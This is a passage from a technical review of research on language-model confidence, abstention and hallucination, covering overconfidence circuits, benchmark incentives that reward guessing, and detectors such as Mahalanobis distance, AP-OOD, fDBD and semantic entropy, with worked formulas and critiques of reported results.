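margin = s(right token) − s(strongest rival)

A readable answer can still have a negative margin, meaning that a rival token scores higher. In 67 to 82 per cent of failures, the rival had an advantage even in the model's average final state, which was linked to how often tokens occur in text. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the right token in at most 5.4 per cent of failures. Raising the support for the right answer to the level typical of the model's successes recovered it in 83 to 92 per cent of failures.

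This second edit requires knowing the right answer in advance, so nobody could use it to correct a model in practice. Also, when the models continued from the corrected first token, they got the full answer right in only 30.5 to 38.0 per cent of the failures.

The researchers also searched for questions that a model got right with one prompt format and wrong with another. They then copied a hidden state from the successful version into the failing one. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the state came from a different question. In such cases, the wrong answer was not caused by a gap in the model's training, since the model could produce the right answer with another format.

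An answer decoded from a hidden state may have been inferred rather than recalled. A decoder could find "Sweden" because the model had stored a person's birthplace or because the person's name suggested it, and comparing "Sweden" with other countries would not distinguish the two. Finding the answer also does not show that the model registered a problem, since two tokens can compete for selection without anything in the network representing the competition as doubt.

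### Does confidence control whether a model abstains?

Researchers may be able to read a signal from a network even if that signal has no effect on what the network does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. They first made the models answer 1,000 factual questions by choosing one of four options. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

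GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent right when it had to choose. With the fifth option, it abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and did so more often where its earlier confidence had been low. If c is that confidence, the fitted relation for a question of average difficulty is roughly:

probability of abstaining ≈ 1 / (1 + exp((c − 0.77) / 0.2))

GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 77 per cent. It would abstain gradually less often as its confidence rose, from about 73 per cent of the time at 57 per cent confidence to about 27 per cent of the time at 97 per cent confidence. Confidence affected abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its subject matter or the availability of relevant documents.

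When GPT-4o could abstain, it answered only 434 of the 1,000 questions, so it must have withheld at least 203 of the 637 answers it had got right before. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7 to 69.1 per cent.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B while it processed new questions. They added or subtracted a direction, calculated as the average hidden state in high-confidence cases minus the average in low-confidence cases. Gemma abstained on 66.5 per cent of the questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between abstaining and the real options, and about a quarter from a change in how confidence led to abstention.

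The way they built the direction weakens the conclusion somewhat. They defined high and low confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A direction built from that gap might directly change the model's preference for the fifth option, abstaining, which would reduce abstention even if the model had no separate estimate of whether it was right.

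The signal was also a poor guide to correctness. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent as the share it answered rose from 33.5 to 93 per cent. If the larger set included all the questions in the smaller one, Gemma got about 51 per cent of the added questions right. A probe on its hidden states just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma decided whether to abstain based on its confidence and had no special access to whether its answer was correct.

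The researchers also asked each model to rate its chosen answer in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the rescaled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But adding the ratings to the probabilities improved predictions of when a model would abstain, in all four models analyzed. The researchers infer that stated confidence and token probability are partly independent, and that each expresses part of a richer internal state.

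These results come from a multiple-choice test that included an option to abstain and an instruction that it is "better to be safe than sorry". The researchers left out a Llama model that still abstained only 4 per cent of the time. An ordinary chat has no "I am guessing" option to choose. The experiment shows that models can act on their confidence when a prompt gives them a way to do so, but not that they do it unprompted.

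### Confident in whatever it said

A model's doubt should be easiest to see when a user asks how confident it is. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced how two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, produce confidence ratings. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

Whenever the answer was wrong, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the true answer, and had it rate its confidence again. They measured the change with the scores for the number tokens, before the model picked one:

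L = mean score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − mean score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

In many cases, L fell sharply when a true answer replaced the model's false one, so the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the truth. The researchers used these cases to find the components that raise stated confidence.

They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to L. In Qwen, the 3,000 most important connections made up less than 0.6 per cent of the total. In both models, a circuit of that size reproduced more than 70 per cent of the effect on its own, and removing it eliminated 74 to 79 per cent of L. Most of the components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for three different sets of questions.

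Zhao and colleagues then tested what the circuit responds to by replacing Qwen's answer to each question with four others. For example, they replaced "architect", which Qwen had answered when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in L | Top ten components in common with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
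| The true answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A wrong answer lowered confidence almost as much as the true one did, and through the same ten components. The circuit therefore seems to respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave, not whether it is true. If Qwen had inferred a birthplace from a name, this circuit would raise its stated confidence much as it would for a recalled fact.

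The researchers also traced the components that produce the factual answer. By their overlap score, only about three of the ten most important were also among the top ten for stated confidence. One part of the network could therefore contain information about how the model reached its answer that has little influence on the confidence it states.

These results cover only some of the models' confidence ratings. Zhao and colleagues analyzed cases where the true answer lowered confidence and set aside those where it raised confidence. When they traced the excluded cases, none of the top ten components matched those from the main analysis. The models may therefore have a separate mechanism that responds to the truth at least some of the time. The study also examined only numerical ratings, and hedges such as "probably" might come from other components.

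### Better calibration or lower numbers?

If a few components inflate confidence, weakening them should make it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference v between each component's output with the model's own wrong answer and its output with the true answer. They then subtracted a multiple of v whenever the model rated its confidence:

new output = old output − α × v

With α at 0.5, Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA fell from 0.492 to 0.111. But a model that gives every answer the same confidence can also have a low ECE, so this drop does not show whether the adjusted confidence scores help a reader find the wrong answers. AUROC would measure this, but the study reports only ECE, Brier scores and calibration curves.

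The Brier scores allow a partial check. If a model gets a share p of its answers right and always states a confidence of p, its Brier score is p × (1 − p). On PopQA, Qwen's average confidence was 66 per cent and its ECE was 49 points, so about 17 per cent of its answers must have been right. Always stating 17 per cent confidence would therefore give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.141. The table compares that score with Qwen's best results after the adjustment.

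| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

On PopQA and NQ-Open, the adjusted confidence was only slightly better than assigning the same confidence to every answer. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it was worse. Nearly all the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering confidence overall. The small advantage on PopQA and NQ-Open shows that the adjusted confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but the original confidence may have done so equally well.

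Llama's results suggest that a strong adjustment can remove useful information. On PopQA, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 improved its ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but the individual confidence scores were less informative.

The researchers also compared their method with Platt scaling, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its stated confidence with a curve fitted on questions with known answers. The curve normally keeps answers in the same order, so it doesn't improve how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Platt scaling still reached a lower ECE than their method in all four reported comparisons, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQ-Open. Zhao and colleagues present their own adjustment mainly as further evidence that the circuit causes overconfidence,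 and do not claim that it beats such methods.

### What a guess is worth on a test

The circuit studies describe how models come to sound sure, but not why training makes them sound that way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

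Suppose two models can each recall the birthplaces of 60 authors out of 100, and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60 points. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, but also gives its users an average of 30 false birthplaces. A developer who selects the model with the higher score will therefore select the one that never warns users when it is guessing.

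Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers on a scale, and they suspect the model may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with made-up details. They argue that adding more tests for fabricated answers will not help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

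They propose subtracting points for wrong answers instead. If a model has a probability p of being right and loses k points when it is wrong, its expected score for answering is:

expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make it pay only above a chosen confidence t, one sets the two equal and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

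A threshold of 50 per cent needs a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent needs 3 points and 90 per cent needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1 point, the model that guesses 40 birthplaces would score 40 points (60 + 10 − 30), and the one that abstains would still score 60.

Some school exams already penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust to it. Otherwise, models that often decline to answer rank higher when the penalty is heavy and lower when it is light, so the ranking depends on a penalty that wasn't in the instructions.

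The algebra is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker, not how much benchmark scores influence the way developers train their models. Models whose developers face the same leaderboards also differ widely in how often they make things up. If grading were the main cause, those rates would probably be more similar.

People's preferences may have the same effect as the tests. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings of answers, then train the language model to get high rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning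 and less so afterwards. This suggests that later training can make a model's confidence less accurate, but either the tests or people's preferences could explain the change.

Stating a threshold also assumes that models can follow it. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. When its measured confidence was 80 per cent, it should have answered at any threshold below 80 per cent, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent. With the same prompt, Gemma rarely abstained until the threshold reached 80 per cent, and the researchers had to reword the instructions to get a usable result. A score with penalties would therefore partly measure how a model interprets such instructions.

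The incentive also explains missing refusals better than missing caveats. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" has no chance of earning a point, but "Sweden, judging by her name" gets full marks if the country is correct and the grader checks nothing else. Such grading neither rewards nor penalizes a model for saying where its answer came from.

Penalties for wrong answers would not change this. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of guessing Lindgren's birthplace correctly from her name alone, it should answer under any penalty below 19 points. It would get the same score whether or not it told the reader that the answer was an inference.

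## Can extrapolation be detected when the training data cannot be searched?

Right-or-wrong grading does not reward a model for indicating that it inferred an answer, so people have to detect the inference themselves, usually without access to the training text. Researchers have built detectors that need only the model. These use its hidden states, its token probabilities, or its answers to the same question asked many times.

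A detector can look for an unfamiliar input, an inferred answer or a wrong answer. Even in simple cases, one can occur without the others, though papers often treat them as one problem.

| Question and answer | Unfamiliar input | Inferred answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindgren's birthplace, with the question spelled backwards: "Sweden", recalled from a biography | Yes | No | No |
| Lindgren's birthplace: "Sweden", inferred from her name | No | Yes | No |
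| Jansson's birthplace: "Sweden", inferred from her name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lindgren's birthplace: "Stockholm", recalled from a web page with an error | No | No | Yes |

Researchers can easily collect unfamiliar inputs by taking text from another source, and they can find wrong answers by grading the model's output. Labeling which answers the model inferred is much harder, and the main studies of these detectors do not use such labels.

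### Measuring how unusual a text is

One way to detect an unfamiliar input is to compare its hidden states with those of familiar text. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much familiar texts differ from one another:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the new text, μ is the average list for familiar texts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula gives the square of the distance. If the numbers vary independently, it squares each number's difference from its average, divides that by the number's variance and adds up the results.

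Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 10 among familiar texts and another has a standard deviation of 1. A text that differs from the average by 10 on the first number gets a distance of 1. A text that differs by only 5 on the second number gets a distance of 25, because familiar texts almost never differ that much on it.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied this to a model they had fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged the final hidden states over all the tokens of an article, did the same for its summary, and estimated μ and Σ from 10,000 BBC examples.

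A text can also be far from the BBC average for reasons that would make it unusual anywhere. The researchers therefore subtracted its distance from a background of general web text, which gives the relative Mahalanobis distance:

RMD(x) = MD(x, BBC news) − MD(x, general web text)

A text with a distance of 60 from BBC news and 70 from web text scores −10, so it counts as fairly familiar although it is unlike both. A text with distances of 40 and 30 scores +10 and counts as less familiar, even though it is closer to BBC news than the first text is.

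### Probable text about unfamiliar things

Token probabilities might seem to offer a simpler test, since a model in unfamiliar territory should find its own words less predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ))

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with the two distances, calculating all three from the summaries. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text scores higher than a randomly chosen BBC article.

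| Text given to the BBC model | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Personal stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, meaning the model's summaries of them were usually more predictable to it than its summaries of BBC articles. Stock phrases may be one reason. The model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", and each word of such a phrase can be highly probable even when the phrase has nothing to do with the article.

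The distances were good at finding unfamiliar text but poor at finding bad summaries. People rated summaries from one to five, and the researchers measured how closely each score's ranking matched the ranking from those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For BBC articles, perplexity reached 0.256 and the relative distance only 0.053. For the dialogues, perplexity fell to 0.068. When the researchers pooled familiar and unfamiliar texts, perplexity reached 0.300, the relative distance 0.385 and a combination of scores 0.422. Distance therefore helps mainly by identifying kinds of text that the model handles badly, while perplexity helps to rank summaries within the kind it knows.

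A model can also produce good output from an unfamiliar source. In a parallel translation experiment, none of the scores flagged legal texts as unfamiliar. These texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them well, so no warning was needed.

### Which tokens to average

Averaging the hidden states of a whole text can hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy example in which each text has two tokens and each token's hidden state is a pair of numbers. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

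Their method, AP-OOD, first rewrites the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w. For each direction, one measures how far the text extends along it, subtracts the figure for familiar text and squares the difference. AP-OOD then replaces the plain average over tokens with attention pooling, a weighted average in which tokens that point along w count for more:

weight of token z = exp(β × w·z) / Σ exp(β × w·z′)

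The sum is over all tokens z′ in the text. The number β controls how unequal the weights are. When β is 0, the weights are equal and the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

The toy example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1 shows the effect. In a familiar text, w·z is 2 for one token and −2 for the other. Their weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. The squared difference from familiar text is about 3.7 for the unfamiliar text and about zero for the familiar one.

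In practice, gradient descent finds the directions by adjusting them to make the distances of familiar texts small. Shrinking every w to zero would make every distance zero, so an extra term penalises short vectors. The language model does not change. Training the directions took 1,000 steps on the hidden states of 100,000 familiar texts.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of familiar texts, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar texts it also accepted. Lower percentages are better, and a detector that guessed at random would accept 95 per cent of unfamiliar texts.

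| Test | Mahalanobis distance | Best other method | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, CNN and Daily Mail | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Summarisation, average of four sources | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
| Translation, average of eight sources | 84.3% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The summarisation results use the hidden states of the articles, and the translation results use those of the translations. AP-OOD missed few unfamiliar articles, but it missed an average of seven in ten unfamiliar sentences for translation. The rate varied widely with the source of the sentences. AP-OOD missed 26.4 per cent of sentences about computing and 94.2 per cent of sentences from a 2014 news test. That test belongs to the same collection as the training data, so it may be a mistake to count its sentences as unfamiliar.

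Perplexity was the strongest competing method in translation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a source sentence has few valid translations, so low probability is more likely to indicate a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries. But Ren and colleagues had found perplexity useless for the same task. On the sentences about computing, its AUROC was 0.343 in their study and 0.913 in the later one. Both teams trained a translation model of the same basic design on the same corpus, but one trained for two million steps and the other for 100,000. Whatever caused the difference, perplexity can work well with one model and fail with another.

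AP-OOD adds little computation, since scoring a text takes much less time than running it through the network's encoder. It needs access to hidden states and a sample of text labeled as familiar. If the model's domain changes, someone has to collect a new sample and train the directions again. Examples of unfamiliar text improve the detector further, but only if they resemble the unfamiliar text it will be used on.

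That requirement is hard to meet for a general chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data are private and extremely broad, and that models go through several phases of training, so it isn't clear which data define what is familiar. Even with a suitable sample, the model's hidden states for a question about Tove Jansson's birthplace might look familiar whether or not it had learned the answer, because this is an ordinary English question about a novelist.

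### The next token as a choice between classes

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses similar ideas to look for wrong answers without a sample of familiar text. It starts from detectors for image classifiers. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other because those are its only options. A language model that lacks a fact also has to choose from a fixed vocabulary.

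To choose a token, the network multiplies its last hidden state z by a weight vector w(v) for each token v, which gives a score s(v). (Some models also add a constant.) The space of possible hidden states therefore divides into regions, one for each token that could come out on top. One of the two detectors, called fDBD, measures how far z would have to move before a rival token c overtook the top token:

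distance to c = (s(top) − s(c)) / ‖w(top) − w(c)‖

Suppose that "Sweden" scores 2 points higher than "Finland", which makes it about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the weight vectors are. The distance is 2 if the difference between the two weight vectors has a length of 1, but only 0.5 if it has a length of 4. The distance therefore contains information that is not in the token probabilities.

fDBD divides these distances by the length of z − μ, where μ is the average hidden state in training. It averages them over the strongest rivals and then over all the tokens in the answer. The other detector, NCI, measures how closely z − μ points in the same direction as the top token's weight vector:

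NCI = cos(w(top), z − μ) × ‖w(top)‖

Low values of either score suggest a wrong answer.

Both formulas need μ, which only the developer can calculate. The researchers replace it with the point where the scores of all tokens are as equal as possible, which they calculate from the weights alone. On one test, this substitute worked better than an average estimated from the test's own training questions (AUROC 0.661 against 0.628).

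The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. CSQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and AQuA has multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Model and detector | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
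| Qwen-2.5-7B, perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

fDBD beat perplexity every time, by 3 to 11 points. Its lead over the best of the other methods was sometimes much smaller. On GSM8K with Qwen, a method that compares several answers for contradictions reached 0.762. That method has to generate extra answers, while fDBD increased the time per token by only about 2 per cent.

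The detectors aren't trained, so training can't tie them to one subject, although the researchers used some questions from each set to choose how many rivals fDBD should consider. On TruthfulQA, where models answer in their own words, both detectors had an AUROC of about 0.68, against 0.64 for perplexity. A user would need a threshold to decide which answers to check, but AUROC doesn't show whether one threshold would work for every subject.

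Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, whose answers, such as a birthplace, are often only a few tokens long. Despite their origin, the detectors also don't measure how familiar a question is. A model can get even an ordinary common-sense question wrong because two familiar associations compete. If a Swedish name makes the model strongly favour "Sweden", the hidden state will probably be far from every boundary, as it would be for a recalled fact.

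### Training a probe on marked answers

With a few hundred of a model's answers marked right or wrong, someone can train a probe to predict the mark from the model's internal signals. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of signal under the same conditions, using five models and seven sets of questions.

Simple probes on hidden states or attention were hard to beat when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions. They needed only about 128 to 256 marked answers to reach useful accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested the probes on a different set of questions, and fell further when the format also changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Probes on hidden states lost most of their advantage, probably because they had learned features of the particular task. Accuracy fell less with compact signals,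 such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

Asking a model for a one-sentence explanation before its answer generally made the probe worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though it did not make the answers less accurate. A probe trained on direct answers may therefore need retraining when the developer changes the prompt.

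This kind of probe detects wrong answers because it is trained on labels that mark them, so it would learn not to flag a correct guess about Lindgren. The same method could use labels that distinguish recalled answers from inferred ones, but someone would first have to produce those labels.

### Asking the same question ten times

A user without access to hidden states can ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Counting each wording as a separate answer would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Sweden" and "She was born in Sweden" give the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore measures disagreement after grouping answers by meaning. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in *Nature* in 2024.

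Another language model usually does the grouping. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these shares can be calculated from counts when a closed model's probabilities are unavailable.

Suppose that a model names Tove Jansson's birthplace ten times and says Sweden seven times, Finland twice and Denmark once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is:

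−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the most possible with ten answers.

If all ten answers are "Sweden", the entropy is 0 even though every answer is wrong. Entropy therefore can't detect a misleading analogy that the model draws every time. Even if the name leads the model to answer "Sweden" with a probability of only 0.95, all ten answers will be "Sweden" about 60 per cent of the time.

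Semantic entropy can detect extrapolation when the similar cases suggest different answers. If a model is guessing a person's country from their name, a name common in Spain, Mexico and Argentina might produce all three countries. But if the name strongly suggests one country, the model will give the same answer repeatedly, whether or not it is right. Rewording the question may not help either, since answers based on surface cues can be as stable across rewordings as recalled ones.

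Disagreement can also be harmless. A strict grouping would separate "Vimmerby" from "Sweden" because only the first implies the second. Five answers of each kind would give an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though most people would accept all ten. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) instead groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which makes the groups easier to inspect. It reports competitive results, with limited loss from replacing the usual grouping.

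The score also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is zero whatever the model has learned. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, note that researchers still have a limited understanding of how sampling affects such estimates. They also treat prompt wording as a separate source of uncertainty, which repeating one prompt cannot measure.

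### How well do the methods find wrong answers?

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on trivia questions, school mathematics and biographies. Each biography contains many facts, so a detector has to judge more than one short answer. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe needs hidden states, which are not available for GPT-4o-mini.

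| Model and detector | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, trained probe | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3 8B, semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3 8B, stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |

The probe led on trivia and mathematics but fell behind on biographies, where every method tested on Llama scored between 0.636 and 0.698. Semantic entropy also scored lower on biographies and mathematics than on trivia. It needs no training, even for a new subject, but longer answers are harder to group by meaning.

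Stated confidence did much better here than in the small models that Pandey and colleagues tested, where it was no better than chance. Asking a model how sure it is may therefore be worthwhile for some models and questions, and it requires only one extra reply.

Semantic entropy did worse in Liu and colleagues' tests of reasoning, with AUROCs from 0.591 to 0.696. They suggest this is because valid solutions can take many different paths. But their main comparison used only three answers per question, which allows only three entropy values (0, 0.64 and 1.10 nats) when all samples count equally. This may have put the method at a disadvantage.

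Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* puts the extra compute for semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer. A semantic entropy probe avoids most of this extra compute by learning to predict the entropy from the hidden states of one pass. But if a model draws the same wrong analogy every time, the entropy the probe learns to predict is zero. Such probes can also perform poorly in new domains. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports that, on Qwen2.5-32B, a probe trained on graded confidence labels did substantially better outside its training domain than either a semantic entropy probe or a probe trained on right and wrong answers.

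### When the prompt asks for an analogy

In most of these tests, nobody knows whether the model answered by analogy. In *Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead told GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to use analogies, by first recalling similar problems with solutions and then solving the new problem. They used 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 programming problems from Codeforces.

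They tested six measures of uncertainty that need only the model's text. The most consistent was kernel language entropy, which is related to semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups. A simpler measure of shared wording did better on mathematics but worse on code. The other four were close to useless or worse than random.

To score a measure, one discards the most uncertain answers first and tracks how good the remaining ones are. The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area under the resulting curve with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

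PRR = (area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

Kang and colleagues define PRR so that 0 means no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means perfect. Chen and colleagues print a formula without the random baseline, but that formula could not produce the negative values they report, so they probably used the version that includes the baseline.

The table gives PRRs for kernel language entropy. The researchers scored the recalled problems separately from the final response.

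| Model and task | Direct answer | Recalled problems | Response with analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.103 | 0.354 | 0.187 |
| GPT-3.5, programming | 0.098 | 0.289 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 0.115 | 0.389 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4, programming | 0.121 | 0.317 | 0.215 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that recalling similar problems makes the models less uncertain, and that most of the remaining uncertainty comes from applying the old solution to the new problem. Neither conclusion follows from PRR, which depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the answers and would be the same if every score were ten times as high. The results show that the uncertainty measure was better at identifying bad recalled problems than bad responses as a whole, and better at identifying bad responses when the prompt asked for an analogy than when it did not.

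Even so, a PRR of about 0.2 is only a fifth of the way from random to perfect ordering. The paper's two results tables also give different scores for the measure of shared wording, with 0.101 in one and 0.028 in the other for GPT-3.5 on programming. In addition, the paper says kernel language entropy is calculated within one response, whereas Kang and colleagues define it across several.

When a prompt asks a model for similar problems, the reader can judge whether they are relevant, which an uncertainty score doesn't allow. But the model wrote them because it was prompted to, so the experiment doesn't show how to detect an analogy in an ordinary answer. A model may also reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes down.

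### Testing for the inference itself

The closest existing test for an inferred answer is still Saynova and colleagues' classifier, which sorts completions by their causal-tracing results. It requires full access to the network and many runs for each answer. A probe on hidden states would need less computation to use, but its labels would have to come from a sorting procedure such as their PRISM or from a model with searchable training text. Hidden states also differ between models, so a probe trained on an open model would not work directly on a closed one.

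A user can run a rough test from outside the model by asking where a novelist was born and then changing the name. If the model answers "Sweden" as readily for an invented novelist with a Swedish name as for Astrid Lindgren, the name alone is enough to produce the answer. That doesn't prove that the model inferred Lindgren's birthplace, because it may also have learned the fact.

A refusal for the invented name is also inconclusive. A familiar name can suppress a refusal, so the model might decline to guess about the invented name and still be guessing about Lindgren.

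## Can a model be taught to say that it is extrapolating?

Labels that separate recalled answers from inferred ones are hard to get, so researchers usually train models instead to estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Readers could still use that estimate as a warning that a question is unfamiliar to the model, as long as the estimate stays accurate on subjects the training did not cover.

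### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this on ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. (Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own knowledge.) The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without writing out their reasoning. The researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, and defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it assigned to the right one.

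They then trained each model to predict this accuracy before it answered. They attached a linear probe to the final hidden state, added a small set of adjustable weights to the network, and trained both to reduce the squared difference between the probe's output and the accuracy. The altered network can no longer answer questions, so the original model is still needed to answer them.

The researchers kept whole topics out of the training, which together made up about a tenth of the questions in each set. They held out ophthalmology, physiology and skin from the medical set; computer science, history and philosophy from the academic set; and multiplication by a single digit from the arithmetic set.

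Before training, the models' stated confidence percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation rose to 0.73, with increases for every model and every set of questions.

Some of this rise may come from the change of method, because the earlier figure uses a number that the model wrote and the later one uses the probe's output. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so the researchers had no exact baseline. The models also did not learn to write the probe's number in their answers, so a developer who wanted to warn readers would have to display it or train the model to write it.

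### Accuracy on nearby topics, consistency elsewhere

Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are. For a question with M options, where option j has probability pⱼ, it is:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

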